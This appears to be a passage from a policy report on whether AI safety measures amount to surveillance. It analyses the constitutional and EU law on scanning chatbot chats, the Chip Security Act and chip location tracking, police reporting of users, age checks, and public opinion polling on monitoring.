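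The government might argue that customers consented in the terms of service, but courts disagree on whether such terms amount to consent. A federal court in California held that a Microsoft user had consented to a search of his online folders. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), however, an appeals court held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms let it look at them. Lu notes that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud terms leave customers in control of their data and include no notice of monitoring for the police.

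If Lu is right, the government could still see the data with a warrant. But a provider without the key can't obey a warrant unless it builds a way in, often called a backdoor. Lu argues that an order to build one would violate the First Amendment:

- Courts have held that computer code can be speech. Encryption software does a job, but it also expresses the company's position on privacy.
- An order to write a backdoor would make a provider contradict its promises to customers, which amounts to compelled speech.
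- Courts would uphold such an order only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Security is compelling, but a backdoor would expose every customer in order to find a few, and those few could add encryption of their own.

No court has settled the question. In 2016 Apple fought an order to help the FBI get into an attacker's iPhone, partly on free-speech grounds, but the FBI found another way in.

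Lu's First Amendment argument is weaker than the Fourth Amendment one. Customers never read a provider's decryption code, and the provider could tell them that the law required it. Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can wiretap them, although it doesn't require the companies to break encryption when they have no key. A court could treat a backdoor as a similar design rule. A backdoor would endanger every other customer, which is a good reason to oppose it whether or not code is speech.

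### Reading chats

Encryption gives most chatbot users little protection, because the company has to process their messages as ordinary text. Their constitutional protection depends on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, courts applying *Carpenter* tend to ask how revealing the data is, how much it covers, and whether its collection is inescapable and automatic. Chats can reveal intimate thoughts directly, and chatbot use is spreading fast. The weakest point in the case for protecting chats was that people choose to type each question. Fifteen months after the commentary, *Chatrie* rejected much the same argument about people who had chosen to turn on Google's tracking, so chatbot users now have a better case.

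No federal court appeared to have decided the question by May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Some courts may be unsympathetic to privacy claims. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, Fallon notes.

A federal statute may protect chats even if the Constitution does not. The Stored Communications Act generally requires a warrant for the contents of stored communications. Two surveillance experts cited by Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, argue that a prompt to an AI system counts as contents even if no other person receives it. The act also allows companies to tell the police about a user in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require them to.

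Investigators have already used a warrant to find a ChatGPT user. According to the Congressional Research Service, an unidentified suspect in a child-exploitation case told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify who had typed that prompt. A warrant for everyone who had asked how to grow a pathogen would be far broader. In 2024 one appeals court held that a warrant for the phones near a crime was a "general" warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. *Chatrie* left open whether such warrants are general.

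### When does a company's scan become the government's?

If a company searches its customers' files for its own reasons, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. If it is really working for the government, it does. The Supreme Court has set no clear test for telling these apart, and Lu describes three that regional appeals courts use:

- The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends.
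- The First Circuit looks at how far the government instigated or controlled the search, and at the company's main aim.
- The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, and whether the two cooperated. A single yes is enough.

Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. Appeals courts have accepted that arrangement, and the Ninth Circuit explained in *United States v. Rosenow* that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Companies also had their own reasons to scan. Microsoft, for example, said such images could damage its reputation, and an AI company could give the same reason for looking for people who want to make bioweapons.

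A law that ordered companies to scan would be much harder to defend. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal fell in between. Lu thinks it would not have made cloud providers into government agents, because it required reports but no active monitoring. However, providers would have had to report what they had reason to believe as well as what they knew. A provider that feared a penalty for missing something might start searching, and a court could then decide that the government had caused the search.

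Even if a company's scan is lawful, the police may need a warrant to open what it found. When software had flagged a file but no employee had looked at it, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that the government went too far by opening it without a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagreed, and the Sixth relied on the accuracy of Google's system, which matched files against known images. A classifier that judges newly written messages is likely to make many more mistakes. Requiring a warrant for unviewed files protects users from police searches, but it also gives companies a reason to have staff read flagged conversations before calling the police, so that their reports hold up in court.

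The other main precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records on their customers and report some transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered to the ruling that the government needed legal process to see the records, that the act covered specific kinds of transaction, and that the records clearly helped law enforcement.

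A case about gun shops also supports record-keeping laws. California requires gun dealers to record what happens in their shops, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected a challenge to the law. According to Law.co's *Richards v. Newsom* (2026), the dealers hadn't shown that a search took place because they didn't claim that the state had seen any recordings. The court also held that the law didn't turn the dealers into state actors. On that reasoning, Congress could probably make chatbot companies store conversations if investigators needed a warrant to read them. But gun shop customers know that other people can hear them, so recording them intrudes less than storing private chats.

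A law on reporting chats could satisfy the Constitution and still lead companies to report mostly innocent people. Under the banking and child-abuse laws, banks and online services each file millions of reports a year. Banks must report large cash transactions even when nothing looks wrong, so most of those reports concern lawful business. Mistaken reports can do serious harm. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father over photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

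### Compute totals or records of chats?

Lu and de Mello Barreto agree that companies can lawfully report what they already know, and both want any monitoring to be narrow. They differ on how much more the government should require. Lu would limit reports to objective facts such as compute totals, and accepts that regulators would then learn less. De Mello Barreto, like Lior, worries that a duty to report would lead companies to monitor chats less. The companies might even move chats to encrypted systems and users' own devices, where they couldn't read them.

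The commentary therefore considers requiring companies to keep some chat records and scan automatically for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. Its possible safeguards include deleting the data after a fixed period and banning companies from sending unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. The data also could not be used to pursue other crimes. Independent boards would review the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

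These safeguards would protect users, but a law requiring scans would still compel companies to search, because even a narrow scan is a search. Courts upheld the child-abuse law because it doesn't order companies to search. A duty to keep records has firmer support in *Shultz* and the gun-shop ruling. Lu's approach is more likely to survive a legal challenge, but it would miss someone who used an existing chatbot to plan an attack, because compute totals don't show what users asked the chatbot.

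### Europe, and people outside the United States

European Union law has no third-party doctrine, so people keep their rights over data they give to a company. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit privacy only if the limit is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. A law to scan every chat would have to pass both tests. The EU's general data protection law also binds companies directly and requires them to collect no more personal data than they need. A compute report on a large laboratory would raise few problems, because that law protects people and not corporations.

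The EU's Court of Justice has applied these tests strictly to laws that make phone and internet companies store records about everyone. In 2014 it struck down an EU directive that required this, and in 2016 it ruled that countries couldn't require general storage of traffic and location data to fight crime. In 2020 it allowed countries to require such storage for a limited period when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security. A government could argue that AI-assisted bioweapons are such a threat, but it would need evidence and would have to justify each extension.

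In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a law that required Telegram to help decrypt messages. It found that weakening encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone. Lu makes the same point about backdoors, but the court reached it without having to treat code as speech.

People outside the United States get much less protection from American law. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, notes that a surveillance statute known as Section 702 and a presidential order authorise American agencies to intercept these foreigners' communications. An EU-US agreement lets companies send Europeans' data to America. An order by President Biden added safeguards against surveillance, but Irion questions how much they protect anyone under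 the current administration.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required identity files only on foreign cloud customers. The student in Nairobi would have had a file, but probably could not argue in court that the government needed a warrant to demand it, though an American could at least make that argument about her own records.

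## Where have AI safety measures been resisted as surveillance?

Objectors have criticised three kinds of AI safety measure as surveillance: tracking exported chips, reporting chatbot users to the police, and checking users' ages. The criticism is much stronger against police referrals and age checks, which make companies collect information about their users, than against chip tracking, which mostly concerns machines in data centres.

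### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act aims to stop smugglers from moving American AI chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025 (Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, 2025). According to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, smugglers usually claim that the chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then reship them. They rely on exporters having no technical way to check. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024.

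Under an early version of the Chip Security Act, exporters would have had to tell the Commerce Department if they had credible information that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with its location check. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the department would also have studied two stronger measures: workload verification, which checks what a chip is computing, and a way to slow a chip or switch it off. Much of the later argument has been about those two measures rather than location.

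Legislators have since softened the bill. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require companies to install location trackers or remote shutdown features, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

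The sponsor offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It describes several ways to comply. Inspectors could count the chips on site, a trusted company could certify that it still controls them, or a chip could answer a signal from a server in a known place. The requirements would exempt chips inside the United States and hardware that isn't designed or marketed for AI data centres.

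By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, after changes that Eastland's sources called minimal. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### China questions Nvidia, and Nvidia answers

China, which the act would keep from getting the chips, made the charge most bluntly. In July 2025 its internet regulator met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator asserted that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Two weeks later the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) asked whether the United States was overextending state power in the name of security.

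China has an obvious interest in discrediting American export controls, and the regulator cited American experts for its claim, not its own tests. But the regulator had some reason to be suspicious. The White House's AI action plan, published that July, called for exploring better location tracking. In early August Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, confirmed that officials were discussing changes to chips' software or hardware for that purpose, according to the Taipei Times (2025). His remarks don't show what an H20 could already do.

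MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post within days. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain any of the three and opposes proposals to add a kill switch. It argues that hackers could exploit a hidden control that can disable a chip, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

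The post also cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read people's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison works for a secret control but poorly for a location check, which doesn't decrypt anything.

Nvidia is right that hackers could abuse a remote shutdown, and its interest in selling chips to China doesn't weaken that point. But its post barely addresses location checks. Nvidia even accepts monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent, and it distinguishes features such as "find my phone" from backdoors because they are optional and users control them.

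The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes that distinction in support of the act but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because the act would require some form of check on the exported chips it covers. An owner who disliked the signal might be able to choose an inspection instead, but could not refuse every check.

### Trade groups warn about what customers will believe

American trade groups have opposed the Chip Security Act partly on privacy grounds. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council argues that a tracking mandate would "create the impression" that the US government was tightening its control over American AI. Chinese companies could then advertise their own chips as free of tracking. TechNet, another industry group, fears that foreign governments would respond by restricting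 American hardware or requiring local alternatives.

Both groups are mainly warning about lost sales. Flynn calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, and TechNet argues that the perception of American monitoring could do damage "even if no user data is accessed". Those are reasonable commercial concerns, and a foreign government might object to another country tracking equipment on its territory. But if a customer mistakenly believes that a chip is spying on him, that is a reason to explain the check better and isn't evidence that the check invades his privacy.

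Flynn has a better argument about "workload verification methods", a possibility he found in the version before the committee in March. If the US government made cloud companies report what their customers were computing, it would learn far more than the chips' locations. A drug company might readily accept a location check but refuse to reveal which molecules it was modelling.

The groups also doubted that tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's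 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account alone.

TechNet's practical objection about isolated data centres is also weaker than it sounds. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so their chips couldn't answer an outside signal, but the June text would let these centres use inspections or certification instead. Inspections avoid a constant electronic trail, though an inspector in a server room may learn more about the business than a brief signal would reveal.

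Some of the act's supporters would also profit from it. GeoComply, which co-wrote the report on smuggling, sells location checks. NBC News reported that six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology wrote a letter supporting the act. The companies argue that better security would help American chip makers compete. The chip makers' lobbyists predict the opposite, and neither side's prediction shows how much the government would see.

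### How much would chip tracking reveal?

The Action Fund describes a timing check that would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, a circle of roughly 7,850 square miles, or about the area of Wales. The software would run separately from the customer's work and could not access the model or its data, so an honest data centre operator would reveal almost nothing.

But the Action Fund goes too far when it says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of smuggling or tampering. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end-user. The department could require anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips to supply the information.

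The department could also require companies to report any check that failed to rule out a chip's diversion. The rule would have to allow reasonable time for repairs, but a failed check is much weaker evidence of diversion than a sign of smuggling. If a network fault at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur outlasted the repair period, the owner could be reported to Washington even though every chip was still in its rack.

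How the record affects individuals would depend on who counts as an end-user. If the department lists the company that runs each data centre, it will mostly record large businesses. If it also lists everyone who rents the chips, the record could start to show what small firms and individual researchers are doing. Legislators could avoid that by defining the end-user as the company that controls the hardware.

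The act would fund little direct monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes the equivalent of ten full-time employees at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would work on regulations, licence applications, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress. Companies would do most of the checking, so the small budget limits how closely officials could watch but not how much information companies might collect for them.

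The Action Fund also overstates the protection against kill switches when it says the act "explicitly forbids" them. The June text provides only that nothing in the section directs the department to require one, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. A ban would prohibit the department from requiring remote shutdown under any law. A stronger ban would also prohibit companies from installing it voluntarily.

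The act could become more intrusive later. Two years after it became law, and annually for the next three years, the department would consider stronger mechanisms, including any method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. It could then make some of them compulsory. It would have to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, but it would decide how much risk is acceptable.

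Foster wants to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). His bill could stop smuggled chips from working, whereas the Chip Security Act would only let the government find them. The licensing scheme would also give whoever controlled the licences power over lawful owners. Nvidia's argument about the car's parking brake would apply far better to this bill than to the current one.

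In December 2025, Nvidia presented its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which shows data-centre operators where their chips are. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it also collects data on power use, how busy the chips are, and how quickly they exchange information. These data can reveal more about a customer's work than a location check does, because they help distinguish model training from other jobs. The software can't disable a chip, and customers install it themselves and can audit it.

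Customers could at first decline to use Nvidia's location-tracking tool. By November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, though Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a programme that makes the tool compulsory for some foreign AI cloud companies. As part of the programme, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

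Nvidia can still oppose kill switches without contradicting itself, but it can no longer argue convincingly that customers will accept monitoring only when it is optional. Nvidia made its decision while Congress was investigating how its chips had reached China, so the decision shows only that the company now considers refusing the tracking riskier than accepting it, not that customers welcome it.

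| Measure | What someone would learn | Could it stop a chip from working? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location signal | A chip's approximate position | No | One way to comply with the June text of the Chip Security Act |
| Commerce Department record | Each covered chip's location and end-user | No | Permitted under the June text |
| Fleet Intelligence | Location, plus data on how hard the chips are working | No | Nvidia requires it from some foreign cloud companies |
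| Workload verification | Something about what the chip is computing | No | Commerce would have studied it under an early version |
| Licence to operate | Which chips have permission to run | Yes | Foster plans a bill for 2027 |

The table separates the objection that a measure gives someone control over a chip from the objection that it reveals the owner's business. Both sides often confuse the two. A kill switch raises the first but not necessarily the second, workload verification raises only the second, and a location check raises little of either. The charge of surveillance is therefore mostly unfounded for location checks, better founded for a government list of end-users, and fully justified for a duty to report what customers compute.

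### Reporting chatbot users to the police

Public anger in Canada began because OpenAI reportedly hadn't told the police when it suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. British Columbia's lawsuit and the demands for reporting are both based on the idea that companies should tell someone when they notice a dangerous customer.

That argument is serious because the police would have had about eight months to visit her, though nobody can know whether a visit would have prevented the attack. The case also doesn't show how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Investigators read a killer's conversations because of the killing, but a reviewer has to judge the same words without knowing whether the user will hurt anyone.

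The privacy objection comes from critics such as the Epoch Times columnist who expects Bill C-34 to make companies read more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The columnist opposes the bill on political grounds but has no obvious commercial stake in it. People's chats can contain health problems, family quarrels and violent fantasies they would never act on. Unlike in the chip dispute, the information itself is private, so the charge of surveillance is accurate. Whether the surveillance is justified depends on how narrow and how accurate it is.

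Companies would have to scan every conversation to meet the bill's duty to interrupt certain ones, although supporters can point out that the bill requires no proactive search. The government has been open to amending the bill amid concerns about censorship, but censorship is a separate problem from surveillance, since a company can read everything its customers write without deleting any of it.

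Rejecting the bill would not stop OpenAI from reporting users to the police, because the company has already changed its own rules. OpenAI would still decide what counts as dangerous, how many staff read a flagged chat and what the police receive. The lawsuit gives companies a strong reason to report doubtful cases, and a customer reported by mistake may never find out why the police came.

Opponents of mandatory reporting may therefore do better to ask for a law that limits reporting than for no law. Parliament could let companies report only specific and imminent threats, require a trained person to review the conversation first, and make companies publish how many of their reports were wrong. Such a law would subject Canadians to less surveillance than they may otherwise face from a company trying to avoid another lawsuit.

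### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's A5607 combines strict liability for injuries to chatbot users with limits on chat logs. A privacy group such as EPIC, which wants companies held legally responsible for what their chatbots do, has reason to like both parts.

The liability rule nevertheless gives operators a reason to watch their users. Suppose an operator expects 20 serious injuries a year and pays an average of $5 million for each, or $100 million in total. A monitoring system that costs $10 million and prevents a quarter of the injuries would save it $25 million in damages. These numbers are invented, but any operator that must pay regardless of fault could do a similar calculation.

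Limits on how long chat logs are kept only partly solve this. An operator can scan a message for signs of distress as it arrives and still delete it on time. It might also keep ordinary conversations for the full two years the bill allows, in case it needs them to defend against a lawsuit.

A5607 could encourage operators to monitor for users who might hurt themselves much more than for users planning to kill strangers, because its strict liability covers harm to users. Ordinary negligence lawsuits might still give operators a reason to look for people planning to harm others. The bill would do little about bioweapons, but users in despair might face more monitoring and perhaps get help sooner.

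Operators can reduce injuries without monitoring users by testing a chatbot before release, stopping it from posing as a therapist, or removing features that encourage dependence. Strict liability also encourages these changes, which may prevent more harm than software that tries to detect an emergency after it has begun. The bill would protect privacy better if it let courts order safer design but did not treat the absence of constant scanning as a fault.

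Neither house had passed A5607, so nobody yet knows how operators would respond.

### Age checks

Age checks create the clearest conflict between protecting children and leaving adults alone. California's SB 1119, now law, included an age check when the Assembly's judiciary committee reviewed it. Parents whose children came to harm have supported such rules because a chatbot can't treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult without information about the user's age.

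The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has long opposed mandatory online age checks. It argues that collections of identity documents and face scans attract thieves, that people without the right documents can lose access altogether, and that others may stop asking about an abortion or an abusive partner if they have to identify themselves first. EFF has called the federal GUARD Act a surveillance mandate.

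Supporters of age checks can answer that the chatbot company need not learn anyone's name, because a separate service could look at a document and tell the company only that the user is over 18. That would be an improvement, but the service would still see the document, and users would have to trust it to delete the copy. Estimating age from a face requires a picture instead of a document and makes mistakes, particularly near the age limit.

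EFF's charge is sound even if a legislature decides that the protection justifies the intrusion. An age check applies to everyone who opens the service, including people nobody suspects of anything. It may also let a company connect previously anonymous chats to a name. If names and conversations leaked, people could lose their jobs or marriages, a greater harm than the embarrassment some data-centre owners would face if a list of chip locations leaked.

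The California law shows that this objection doesn't necessarily stop a popular bill. A legislator who voted no could expect opponents to accuse him of voting against protecting children.

### Which safety rules have escaped the charge?

Critics do not appear to have opposed any rule that applies only to AI developers, such as mandatory testing before release or publication of test results, as surveillance to a comparable degree. Companies have attacked such rules for other reasons, including cost, delay, trade secrets and free speech. Privacy groups would have little reason to object unless inspectors also demanded customers' real conversations.

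Rules that treat AI as a product can still intrude on users. A5607 gives operators a reason to monitor users, and SB 1119 requires operators to check users' ages. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have instead presented China's access to chips as a threat, though the bill would mostly track machines. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, committee chairman Brian Mast said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

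The objectors' motives are an equally poor guide to whether an objection is sound. Nvidia sells chips and EFF does not, yet Nvidia's objection to kill switches and EFF's objection to age checks both hold up. The trade groups' privacy argument against location checks is weak because it depends on customers imagining that the checks reveal more than they do, and it would be just as weak coming from a civil-liberties group.

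## Would public support survive the charge of surveillance?

Support for inspecting AI developers would probably survive the charge that it is surveillance. In one American survey, most people found a version of that charge convincing and still favoured making companies disclose information to the government. Support for monitoring users looks much weaker. Most people want companies to report dangerous customers, but companies can't find them without scanning what ordinary customers write, and most people object to the government monitoring ordinary citizens.

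### Reporting a dangerous user

About a month after the Tumbler Ridge killings, pollsters asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether companies like OpenAI should be "legally required to report" it to Canadian authorities when users discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. According to the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), 32% said yes even if the activity was only potentially illegal, and another 45% said yes if it was illegal. Only 9% said no, and 15% weren't sure.

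The institute adds the two yes answers and reports that three-quarters support mandatory reporting. But only the 32% clearly supported reporting people on suspicion, and the larger group chose a much narrower duty. Talking about a crime often isn't a crime, so a company that followed the larger group's answer might report very few people. It might not even have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose account OpenAI judged to fall short of "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

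Older people were more likely to favor the broader duty. Among men, 43% of those aged 55 and over favored it, compared with 17% of those under 35. Among women, the figures were 46% and 25%. Younger people may like the idea less because they tend to use chatbots more and so have more conversations to expose, but the poll didn't test that explanation.

The question also didn't mention how a company would find the users it had to report. Two American polls suggest this omission matters. In January 2024, 73% agreed that online services should "report people who break laws to the government", according to Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters say online services should report lawbreakers to the government* (2024). Four months earlier, only 51% had agreed that such services should "monitor people's online behavior, and report crime to law enforcement", according to Verasight's *A slim majority say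 apps should monitor users and report crime* (2023). The word "monitor" is the most obvious difference between the questions, but it may not explain the whole 22-point gap, because the samples and dates also differed.

Some people support a duty to report without trusting the companies that would carry it out. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Of those who answered, 77% wanted chatbot companies to report suspected violence, yet fewer than 1% "greatly" trusted large technology companies to protect their personal information. The subscribers don't represent Canadians in general, but *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of people in a national sample worried that chatbots would violate their privacy.

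Age checks raise the same problem. The Angus Reid Institute found that 75% of Canadians and 72% of Americans supported banning under-16s from social media, but the question didn't mention that adults might also have to prove their age. El Shennawy reported comments from readers who supported a similar ban but opposed the age-verification technology needed to enforce it. A legislator who counted those readers as supporters could lose them once the bill specified how ages would be verified.

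### Suspects and everyone else

Americans are far more willing to accept government surveillance of suspects than of the public. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult citizens, 75% said it was acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, while 24% said the same about US citizens in general.

People also cared about when the monitoring began. 55% said the government could monitor a citizen's private social media messages only while investigating that person for a crime, 29% said it never could, and 6% said it always could. Warrants are popular for the same reason. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 70% of 1,976 adults agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment.

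These answers are hard to apply to the monitoring of AI use for catastrophic risk. A company would scan conversations mainly to find attackers whom nobody suspects yet, so it would have to scan everyone's. Supporters can accurately describe this as looking for terrorists and opponents as software reading everybody's messages, but the first description would probably poll far better.

These questions concerned monitoring by the government, and people might accept scanning by a company more easily. But 62% of YouGov's respondents said technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' data than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20% said the reverse.

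Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters in March whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" to their technology for analysing citizens' personal data. The table compares the answers with the other polls.

| Poll | Idea, in substance | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid Institute, Canada, March 2026 | Chatbot companies must report illegal activity, or even potentially illegal activity | 77% | 9% |
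| Verasight, January 2024 | Online services should report lawbreakers | 73% | 27% |
| Verasight, September 2023 | Online services should monitor behaviour and report crime | 51% | 49% |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | AI-powered mass surveillance is necessary for safety, rather than too dangerous | 30% | 54% |
| Data for Progress, March 2026 | The government can compel AI companies' help in analysing citizens' data | 29% | 66% |
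| YouGov, June 2026 | Collecting Americans' phone and internet data is justified to fight terrorism and crime, rather than an unnecessary intrusion | 20% | 59% |

Support falls from 77% for reporting a wrongdoer to 20% for collecting everyone's data. The questions also differ in other ways, so the table is not a precise scale. The phrases "mass surveillance" and "unrestricted access" encourage people to answer no. The group that commissioned the March poll campaigns on the issue and announced the results under the title *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). The phrase "people who break laws" encourages a yes, since hardly anyone wants to protect such people.

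Promising a benefit raises support, but not to a majority. When YouGov asked the same people whether they would sacrifice more privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism", 34% said they would, 38% said they wouldn't and 28% weren't sure. YouGov asked them to assume the sacrifice would work, but nobody could honestly promise that for a system that scans chats, because a patient attacker can split up his questions or download a model.

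An opposition campaign could also draw on people's worry that their chats will be exposed. About a third of AI users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, according to DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026). DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits from such findings, but real incidents support that worry. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) recalls that the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024. The campaign would ask people to imagine a stranger reading their recent chats instead of the dangerous machine that most polls on AI regulation ask them to imagine.

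None of the questions in the table is about tracking AI chips. Opponents of location checks would have to persuade people to worry about a data-centre owner's privacy, which is harder than getting them to worry about their own.

### Support that survived a privacy argument

Respondents in the University of Maryland's surveys read a briefing on a proposal and then judge arguments for and against it before saying whether they favour it, whereas ordinary pollsters ask for an opinion straight away. Experts from each side of the debate review the material beforehand to check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the strongest ones in use.

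In the summer of 2025, the university's researchers put several AI proposals to 1,202 American adults. One would make companies tell the government, on request, how they trained AI programs that make important decisions, such as whom to hire or give a loan. Opponents argued that this was government overreach and violated companies' right to privacy. A majority found that argument convincing, but 74% still favoured the proposal, compared with 72% in March 2024.

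The two results are compatible because a respondent can find the overreach argument convincing and the reply even more convincing. The reply was that auditors need the information to do their job and to make sure that companies hadn't collected the data illegally, and it did much better than the overreach argument.

Support also held after a change of government. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, in which 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favoured the rule. People apparently didn't judge it mainly by who would enforce it, although support could have risen in one party and fallen in the other without this showing in the overall figures.

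The survey is good evidence about developer-level measures but much weaker evidence about monitoring users, because the proposal affected the privacy of companies. Concern about personal privacy, if anything, helped the proposal. A respondent who worried that AI companies had taken her data without permission had a reason to let the government inspect their records. The same worry would have turned her against a proposal that let the government inspect her conversations.

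The method also can't measure how many supporters the overreach argument drove away, because everyone read the arguments and there was no comparison group. Respondents read each argument once, beside a reply of similar quality. But opponents of a real bill might spend millions of dollars repeating their argument, and the bill's supporters might not be able to afford a reply.

Fear of surveillance can also increase support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reviews studies in which people became more supportive after learning about specific risks, including the misuse of AI for surveillance. Many Americans already have that fear. In the Morning Consult poll, 54% were very concerned about AI being used to track people's online activity without their knowledge. They may want a law that stops AI companies and police from watching them,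 so an opponent who calls a testing rule "surveillance" could remind them why they wanted regulation.

### Who should do the overseeing?

Americans prefer AI oversight that isn't left to the government or the companies alone. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in October to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency, similar to the one that approves drugs, got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of people trusted none of the bodies listed. In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation.

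The Morning Consult poll found a similar ranking of whom people trusted on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, and the military and AI companies got 14% each. A quarter of respondents didn't know whom to trust. These figures are lower than Navigator Research's, but they don't necessarily mean lower trust, since Navigator Research let people make three choices.

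Distrust of the government doesn't seem to stop people from wanting regulation. One survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. But about six in ten also lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. People who expect both to do badly might still prefer poor regulation to none.

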